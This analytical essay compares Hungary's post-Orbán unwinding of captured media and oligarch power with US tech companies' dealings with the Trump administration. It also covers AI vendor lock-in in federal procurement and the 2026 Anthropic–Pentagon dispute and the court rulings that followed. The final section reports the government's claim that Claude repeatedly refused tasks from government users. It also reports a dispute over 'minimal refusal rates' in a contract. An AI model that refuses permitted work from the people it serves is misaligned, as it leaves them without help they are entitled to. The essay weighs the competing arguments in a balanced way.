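Orbán's party, Fidesz, still lost the 2026 election. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives the final count as 53.18% for Tisza, Péter Magyar's party, and 38.61% for Fidesz. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats. It won 96 of the 106 single-member districts, according to D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026), and turnout was a record 79.6%. The rules favoring the largest party, which had previously helped Fidesz, helped Tisza win a bigger majority than Fidesz ever had.

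Magyar belonged to the Fidesz elite until early 2024, so he knew the system and was hard to dismiss as a left-wing outsider. He reached voters through hundreds of local rallies and Facebook, which Orbán's allies did not own.

The allied media shrank within weeks of the change of government, because the state stopped paying for them. In June hundreds of journalists at Mediaworks, the main publisher in the foundation, received dismissal notices, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Political Wire's *Orban’s Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026). The portal Pesti Srácok dismissed its entire staff. The daily Magyar Nemzet dismissed half of its staff and announced that it would become a weekly, as Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026) reports. Népszabadság is back in print, also as a weekly.

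Formal powers also changed hands quickly. Under Orbán, Fidesz had nominated every member of the council that regulates the media. The governing party and the opposition now each nominate half. In August, parliament elected Baka, the judge Orbán had removed, as president by 140 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the vote.

Recovering property has been much slower. In July, parliament created an asset recovery office that can inspect financial records and refer cases to prosecutors. Its head, Anna Unger, estimates that between 20 and 60 trillion forints (roughly €55 billion to €160 billion) of public wealth was stolen, according to Budai (2026), in *Unger Anna szerint 20–60 ezer milliárd forint lehet az ellopott közvagyon*. The wide range suggests that the true amount is unknown. By August, Mészáros had repaid the equivalent of 150 million Czech crowns, about 0.14% of his fortune of 107 billion,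 based on the figures in Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026).

The authorities have made more progress on other fronts:

- In September the state took over the assets of dozens of foundations that Orbán's government had set up to hold public property. PCH24.pl's *Węgry* (2026) reports that this was one of the conditions for €16 billion of EU money, and that lawsuits are likely.
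- In November the authorities froze about €24 million belonging to a former development minister, Miklós Seszták, whom they had arrested on corruption charges, according to Mediapool's *Унгарските власти запорираха 24.4 млн. евро на бивш министър на Орбан* (2026).
- Prosecutors have reopened the Elios case, eight years after the police closed it.

On 3 December the Constitutional Court struck down parts of a law meant to protect state assets. *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026), in the German-language paper Pester Lloyd, calls it the "Lex MBH-4iG" after a bank and the telecoms group. The law would have let investors holding 60% of a closed-end fund replace its manager. Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary’s Constitutional Court Rules Against Capital Markets Amendments* (2026) explains that the court accepted this where the state holds a majority of the fund, but not where it would help private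 majority owners at the expense of small investors. Baka had sent the law to the court three months after Magyar's party elected him.

That referral is some evidence that the new government tolerates checks on its power. A two-thirds majority that replaces the president and the heads of public broadcasting within a few months can otherwise look a lot like Fidesz's in 2010. Fidesz compares the asset recovery office to the communist secret police. Journalists make milder complaints that Magyar's cabinet doesn't publish its agendas and that he attacks individual news outlets online. By Scheppele's test, the difference depends on whether the changes remove checks on the people making them, and giving the opposition half of the media council adds a check.

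### How reversible was it?

Scheppele wrote in 2018 that the crowds who cheer such leaders will find them "impossible to remove" once the constitutional system is gone. She rated Hungary's chances of recovery below Poland's, though she allowed that some of these regimes might have a democratic rebirth. Taken literally, her claim was wrong about Hungary, because after 16 years in power Orbán lost an election held under rules his own party had written. The Southern Pacific and Standard Oil stayed dominant for about twice as long.

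The reversal still depended on a good deal of luck. Tisza needed 133 seats to change the constitution. If seats had been proportional to votes, it would have had about 106, enough to govern but not to rewrite the constitution or remove officials whose terms it protected. The EU was also withholding billions of euros until Hungary's government changed its laws. An AI company that dominated the US government would face no comparable outside pressure.

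Anything that needed continuing support from the state proved easiest to undo. The pro-Orbán press collapsed when state advertising stopped, but Orbán's allies kept their fortunes because they already owned the property, and Mészáros still has nearly all his money. A subsidy to an AI company would be similarly easy to stop, but the company would keep its data centres and trained models after losing its political allies.

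### Who held the upper hand

The Hungarian owners mostly depended on Orbán. They gave hundreds of media outlets to the foundation without payment, which suggests they were not free to treat the outlets as their own. Lajos Simicska, an old friend of Orbán's who had run the party's finances, is the clearest example. His construction company won large public contracts, and he owned the newspaper Magyar Nemzet. In 2015 he publicly broke with Orbán. His company lost its public work, and his newspaper closed days after Fidesz won the 2018 election. He sold his businesses that summer, by which time Mészáros had taken his place.

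Russia's big businessmen started from a much stronger position. In the mid-1990s a weak government sold them oil and metal companies cheaply, and they helped to finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of the oil company Yukos for a little over $300 million and became the richest man in Russia. He earned his money by selling oil on the world market, so unlike Mészáros, he didn't need government contracts.

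After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, he is widely reported to have offered to let these men keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties, lobbied parliament against oil taxes and discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. In February 2003 he raised corruption at a televised meeting with Putin. Armed agents arrested him on his plane that October. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in 2005, and he stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in 2013. The state claimed huge back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days.

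Khodorkovsky's defenders call the case political, and the timing supports them, but many fortunes of the 1990s did involve broken laws. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights, but held that he had not proved the whole prosecution was politically motivated. Because most of the other owners were open to similar charges, Putin could threaten all of them by prosecuting one.

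So an owner with an independent income isn't necessarily safer than one who depends on the state for money. Neither Simicska nor Khodorkovsky was protected by a court or regulator that could refuse the leader. American technology companies have independent incomes and can also turn to much better courts.

### American technology firms and President Trump

Donald Trump had poor relations with the largest technology companies in his first term. During his second, they and their leaders have given him money, gifts and public praise. Elon Musk also worked in the government, which makes him a separate case.

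| Company | What it or its leaders gave | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $1 million for the inauguration; $25 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump | Pressed Canada to drop a tax on digital services; took Meta to trial over Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Alphabet (Google) | $1 million for the inauguration; $24.5 million to settle a similar lawsuit | Same pressure on Canada; kept asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser |
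| Amazon | $1 million for the inauguration; a reported $40 million for a film about Melania Trump | Same pressure on Canada; obtained a $2.5 billion settlement over Prime subscriptions |
| Apple | $1 million from its chief executive, Tim Cook; a plaque on a gold base; a $600 billion investment pledge | Exempted smartphones from some tariffs; later threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones |
| Nvidia | $1 million for the inauguration; a share of its revenue from China | Blocked and then allowed sales of certain AI chips to China |
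| OpenAI | $1 million from its chief executive, Sam Altman; $25 million from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a pro-Trump super PAC | Hosted the launch of its Stargate data centre project at the White House |

X, Musk's social network, paid about $10 million to settle a third lawsuit. All three lawsuits concerned the suspension of Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In 2022 a judge had dismissed the one against Twitter, as X was then called, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. So the companies paid nearly $60 million to settle claims they would probably have beaten. Most of Alphabet's payment went towards a new White House ballroom. The White House also lists Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft as donors to the ballroom.

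Companies often donate to the inaugurations of presidents from both parties, and the law doesn't limit how much they can give. But Amazon gave about $58,000 to Trump's first inauguration, so the $1 million it gave in 2025 was unusual.

### What links the gifts to the favours

Timing is the only evidence for most of these exchanges, and it is weak evidence. The administration also had its own reasons to do some of what the companies wanted. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, before any of the inauguration gifts. Bribery law wouldn't cover most of the other exchanges. Prosecutors have to show an exchange for a specific official act, and in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court ruled that arranging meetings for a donor does not by itself count as one.

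Trump's own remarks are better evidence. In April 2025, days after smartphones became exempt from his new tariffs, he told reporters that he had recently helped Tim Cook. When asked that January whether Meta had ended its US fact-checking programme because of his threats against its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, he answered "Probably". In 2024 he had written that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in the election. These remarks show that personal access got results and that Trump believed his threats worked, but they don't show that anyone agreed to a deal.

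Critics who think the firms have captured the executive point to what the industry as a whole received. The Trump administration has few rules for AI and wants fewer. It threatened trade penalties against countries that tax or regulate American platforms, and Canada withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025, hours before the first payments were due. Nvidia's case fits this reading well. The government blocked sales of the company's H20 chip to China in April 2025 on national security grounds, then reversed the decision in July, within days of a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In December Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The cost to Nvidia was small compared with what it stood to earn.

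The other reading is that the president disciplines the companies, which explains several events that capture doesn't. Nvidia had to promise the government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China, and later 25% for the H200, which seems to conflict with the constitution's ban on export taxes. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. In August 2025 he demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for grants, most of which Congress had already promised it. When a news site reported in April 2025 that Amazon would show customers how much tariffs added to prices, the White House called this a hostile act, Trump phoned Jeff Bezos, and Amazon said the same day that it wouldn't happen.

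The companies' money also failed to end the competition lawsuits against them. Zuckerberg lobbied Trump to settle the government's case against Meta, according to the Wall Street Journal, but it went to trial in April 2025. A judge ruled for Meta in November, and the government appealed. A judge also let Google keep Chrome. If the companies had captured the executive, they would probably not have needed judges to protect them from it. The administration's blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026 is further evidence that it will punish an AI company that refuses to give it what it wants.

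Both readings are probably partly right. The industry has got much of the policy it wanted, but each company has little protection if the president turns on it. Russia was similar under Putin, where business as a whole did well while individual owners learned to be careful. This vulnerability also gives companies a reason to keep paying, since a friendly rival can pick up the contracts and exemptions that a critic loses.

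American companies can still resist the government in ways that Simicska and Khodorkovsky could not. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them. Small importers had helped to bring the case, while the largest technology companies had sought exemptions instead of suing. A later president could also reverse the export permissions and restart enforcement, although chips already sold to China would stay there.

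Power would shift towards the companies if agencies depended on them so heavily that punishing one would disrupt the government's own work. Some dependence is evidently not enough to protect a company, since Amazon already supplied cloud computing to the CIA and other agencies when the White House attacked it over tariff prices.

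## AI companies inside the US government, 2024 to 2026

In less than two years, frontier AI models went from a few pilot projects in the US government to everyday office tools. In September 2026 a Pentagon official announced that more than two million people had used GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The companies achieved this through ordinary sales to willing agencies. Whether they also gained power depends on how hard it would be for the government to stop using their products.

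### How the models got in

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the military's classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In November 2024, Anthropic agreed to supply its model, Claude, through software made by Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir sells software that connects frontier models to an agency's data, but doesn't develop the models itself.

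In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported. Civilian agencies got even easier access. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a series of offers that were close to free:

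| Company | Announced | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | one year |
| Anthropic | 12 August 2025 | $1, open to all three branches of government | one year |
| Google | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | through 2026 |
| xAI | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months |

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The platform had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). But ChatGPT and Grok (xAI is now part of SpaceX) arrived only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).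 Claude never arrived, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Google therefore had almost nine months to make Gemini the product that most of the military knew.

### What the companies agreed to

The best evidence on the July 2025 contracts comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

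All four companies agreed to a two-way exchange of information. The military could brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, forecast the risks of their own future models and take part in simulated crises with Pentagon staff. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also placed company engineers inside the military, including in the commands that run operations.

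Arms manufacturers have long advised the military on what to buy, and a customer that knows little about a new technology has good reason to ask its makers. But a supplier that helps write the purchasing strategy can steer it towards its own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the risks of what they sell. The records are good evidence that companies had access, but they don't show whether any company changed a decision.

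One disputed record describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request from the military. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that a government lawyer first confirmed this record was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. Outsiders can't check, because the government blacked out the matching part of the later version. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI for more control, and OpenAI was able to refuse.

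### Who owns Maven

Palantir's position looks stronger than that of any frontier AI company. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System. The system puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, suggests which weapons could reach a target, and lets an officer order the strike from the same screen.

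Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. The purchasing records fit this. Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that the Pentagon had published a notice that year justifying a purchase of Palantir's proprietary Maven software without competition. In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps announced a licence from Palantir that covers every Marine, in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

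Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and expected the number of users to grow "from hundreds to thousands", according to Breaking Defense (2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. The deputy defence secretary also ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

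The military has a good reason to want Maven. According to CSIS, an Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That also makes Maven hard to give up, because a headquarters that has reorganised around 20 people can't easily go back to 2,000.

Owning the software gives Palantir a say over price, upgrades and how other products connect, but it doesn't let the company choose targets. Palantir says it designed Maven so that other vendors can plug in their own software. That is useful to the military, but those vendors then depend on Palantir's platform too.

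### How much money is involved

Federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026, according to *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza's summary of their research for the Brookings Institution. The contracts' potential value, which includes everything agencies could still choose to order, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of the potential value. Only 28 of the 441 federal agencies had an AI contract, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

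Agencies have committed less than 8% of the $91.8 billion, and some of the rest may never reach the companies. For example, *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, never got an effective prototype, and moved the contract to another company.

The frontier companies also account for little of the total. Their four Pentagon awards are worth at most $800 million together, less than 1% of the potential value, and the biggest vendors are Palantir and established contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton. But contract value is a poor measure of dependence, because an agency may come to rely more on a chatbot it pays $1 for than on a $10 million study.

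### How lock-in develops

Vendor lock-in usually builds up through a series of reasonable decisions.

1. **A low entry price.** An agency can start using a nearly free product without a fight over its budget. Sometimes the supplier makes the first move. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found cases in which companies brought AI products to agencies that had not specified any need for them.
2. **Work built around one product.** Employees upload files, write instructions that suit one model and set up automated tasks. The military's version of ChatGPT, for example, lets them build custom assistants, which they would have to recreate in Gemini.
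3. **Lost skill.** The people who used to do the work retire or move on. If the agency buys AI as a continuing service, it may also have nobody who understands how the system works.
4. **Security accreditation.** A system that handles sensitive data needs official approval. ChatGPT went through months of security testing, as Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported, while Gemini was already in use.
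5. **A costly exit.** To leave, the agency has to rebuild its tools, retrain its staff, get new approvals and pay for two systems while it moves.

The Pentagon encountered the fourth step when it fell out with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work.

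### What a supplier can gain from it

Suppose an agency uses one company's AI system, and a rival would charge $20 million a year for an equally good one. Moving would cost $60 million, and the agency plans five years ahead. Switching would then cost 60 + (5 × 20) = $160 million over the five years. The current supplier can charge up to 160 ÷ 5 = $32 million a year, or 60% more than the rival, before leaving pays. In general:

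highest price = rival's price + (cost of leaving ÷ years)

The margin depends heavily on the numbers:

| Rival's yearly price | Cost of leaving | Years | Highest yearly price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $60m | 5 | $32m | 60% |
| $20m | $60m | 2 | $50m | 150% |
| $20m | $15m | 5 | $23m | 15% |
| $5m | $60m | 5 | $17m | 240% |

An official who thinks only two years ahead is much easier to overcharge, because the savings from a cheaper supplier have less time to cover the cost of switching.

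The supplier can take some or all of its $12 million a year through contract terms instead of money. It could match the rival's price of $20 million and impose terms that cost the agency up to $12 million a year, and the agency would still be better off staying. Those terms might rule out outside audits, make data hard to export, or restrict what the agency does with the model. The supplier could also charge $26 million and impose terms that cost another $6 million. An auditor who compared only prices would miss much of this.

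Some of these terms might benefit the public, since a company could use the same leverage to forbid domestic surveillance as to forbid audits. On the republican account of domination, the leverage is a concern either way, because nobody outside the company controls how the company uses it.

The example also helps explain the $1 offers. Being the established supplier is worth up to $60 million over five years, so companies competing for that position may give up much of that money in advance by charging low prices. Taxpayers could then roughly break even, but they would still have a supplier that can dictate terms.

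Real suppliers have less leverage than the one in this example, because the federal government can withdraw its other business from a company or ban the company altogether. The example also assumes that the agency knows what leaving would cost, and many agencies probably don't know until they try.

### The Navy's cloud

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, has documented its lock-in to a single cloud supplier unusually well. Its cloud runs on Microsoft Azure and hosts ship-readiness data, weapons testing and wargames for 15 internal users. The Pentagon has four approved cloud suppliers, which normally compete for each order. NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains why only Microsoft could receive the 2025 order for NAVSEA's cloud.

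Engineers had built the cloud entirely with Microsoft's own tools. To move it, NAVSEA would have to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up", repeat the security accreditation and keep both versions running in the meantime. The move would take at least 36 months. The government redacted the estimated cost. Amazon, Google and Oracle each confirmed that they couldn't take over the whole system in its existing form or in the time available.

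The Navy awarded Microsoft a cloud contract without competition in 2025, although it had awarded the previous contract competitively in 2021, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025).

This evidence is weaker because officials who want to skip a competition have to show that only one company can do the job, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to switch. It's also unsurprising that Microsoft's rivals couldn't run a system made of Microsoft parts. Even so, GAO let the exception stand in February 2026, when it rejected a protest from a small company that had held the earlier contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026). Microsoft's order was worth $65 million. NAVSEA also had a $76 million order with Amazon, again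 without competition, so having two suppliers didn't make them compete.

An agency can replace a chatbot more easily than a cloud service, because most AI models take in text and return text, and an employee can paste the same question into another model. This difference shrinks as agencies let models run whole tasks inside their own systems.

### Reasons to doubt the lock-in

The Pentagon knows about the problem and has often bought from several companies. It replaced a plan to give a single company up to $10 billion of cloud work with a contract worth up to $9 billion for several suppliers (Nextgov, *DOD’s Long and Winding Road to (Hopefully) Deploying an Enterprise Cloud*, 2022). In December 2025 the Navy gave cloud orders to Google and Oracle after a competition, according to Gamboa and Nguyen's *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (2025). After its experience with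 Anthropic, the Pentagon made deals with seven companies for AI on classified systems, according to Fine Day Radio's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*.

AI is also getting cheaper. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model, in August 2024. This lowers the government's bills but doesn't remove the supplier's margin. If the rival's price in the example falls to $5 million and leaving still costs $60 million, the supplier can charge $17 million, more than three times the rival's price. Cheaper AI helps more if it also cuts the cost of leaving, which is plausible because AI agents can now do much of the work of rebuilding software. The agency would still have to wait for security approvals.

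Shared access layers probably help the most. GenAI.mil and USAi, a similar service that GSA opened to civilian agencies in August 2025, offer models from several companies through one login. An employee who dislikes one model can try another the same day. Palantir's platform can also work with different models, but Palantir owns it, so easy switching between models weakens the frontier companies without weakening Palantir.

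The government therefore probably still depends only modestly on any single frontier model, but it already depends heavily on the platforms that connect models to its data. A frontier company could gain lasting leverage by building such a platform itself, and OpenAI's engineers inside the military would be well placed to help.

### Britain

Palantir's work for the UK's National Health Service (NHS) is a longer-running example of what can follow a token price. In March 2020 Palantir supplied the NHS with a Covid data system for £1. That December it received a two-year contract worth about £23 million without an open competition. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a competition for a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to provide a data platform across the NHS in England. The competition is evidence against lock-in, although Palantir's more than three years of work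 inside the NHS must have helped.

The British military is following the US military in working with Palantir. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with the company and identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Britain has less leverage over Palantir than the United States does, because it spends less and Palantir is a foreign company. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO bought its own version of Maven in six months and without competition.

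### Multiple suppliers and public capacity

Officials and members of Congress could have stopped most of this, and still can. Contracting officers could insist on portable designs from the start. Maven has only grown so far, but Congress could refuse the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon requested for it and a related system in the 2027 budget, or make the money conditional on public ownership of key parts.

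NAVSEA plans to package future software in open containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run on any company's cloud. In the worked example, a change that cut the cost of leaving a supplier from $60 million to $15 million would shrink that supplier's margin from $12 million to $3 million a year. Making software portable is probably the cheapest remedy, but it has to happen before anyone has built much around one product. GAO has recommended changes to how the government buys cloud services, including better handling of purchases from several vendors. Of the three federal bodies it addressed, one agreed, one disagreed and one didn't comment.

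Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee important parts of its AI, especially the data systems that models draw on. They accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first, and they don't propose that the government stop buying commercial products. If public staff could run a system themselves, their agency could credibly threaten to leave a vendor, even if it never did.

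In a narrower plan, the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a set of data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate. Officials want the centres mainly because they can't train models on classified data in commercial ones. The military would control more of the hardware but would still need models built by others.

Both proposals would shift control from companies to the executive branch, which is an improvement only if courts and Congress keep the executive in check. A president with loyal engineers and government-owned AI would no longer depend on a supplier that might refuse the government's requests.

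## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and lost its military business as a result. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision. The government then blacklisted the company, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it was allowed to.

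### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account, and the two sides mostly agree on the facts it sets out. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use already ruled out both disputed uses, and the Pentagon had never called those restrictions a security risk.

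The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

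Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential to the Pentagon.

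Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving heavier users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day.

On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply chain designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

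### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A serious democratic argument supports his objection. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier added its own rules, the military would have to fight under differing company policies that executives could change.

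There is also a practical objection to Anthropic's limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander might still worry that it would object to the next one. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to letting a supplier keep control over lawful uses when the military depends on that supplier.

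Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not do the job reliably and that mistakes could be grave. A manufacturer is well placed to judge this, much as an aircraft maker is well placed to judge how much a plane can carry. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. This is a claim about what the law ought to be, and an AI company has no special authority to settle it. But Anthropic was declining to sell something, which doesn't normally require any authority. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

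The Pentagon's position is strongest if "lawful" is a firm limit that outsiders enforce, and weaker where the executive's own lawyers interpret the law in secret. Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing limits into a statute, which would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

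| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | A 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
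| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that they violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government should have heard the company before punishing it. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Michael's four-page memo had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a battle. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining justification was that officials didn't trust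 the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. But she objected to the much wider punishment. Nothing in the 2010 law lets a defence secretary ban contractors from unrelated business with a company. By then, the government's lawyers had already given up part of this ban. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

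The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. In reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

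Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see a risk because Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and the argument over the military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The majority rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

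Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should suggest an enemy, as the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", do. The majority read it as skilfully arranging or controlling something, for any reason. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

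Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading is far too broad. Under that reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as certain to manipulate its product, even if the contract openly states the restriction. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, agrees with her. Frazier (2026) does too, arguing in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

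The difference between the statutes explains part of the split, since it is easier to call Anthropic "any person" than "an adversary". But the two courts also saw the same events differently. The majority is right that a missed deadline for a contract term set off the punishment, but a contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth then ordered the whole defence industry to shun the company, or why the official memo included a complaint about the press. Anthropic probably lost the contract because of its refusal, and the public argument probably made the punishment harsher.

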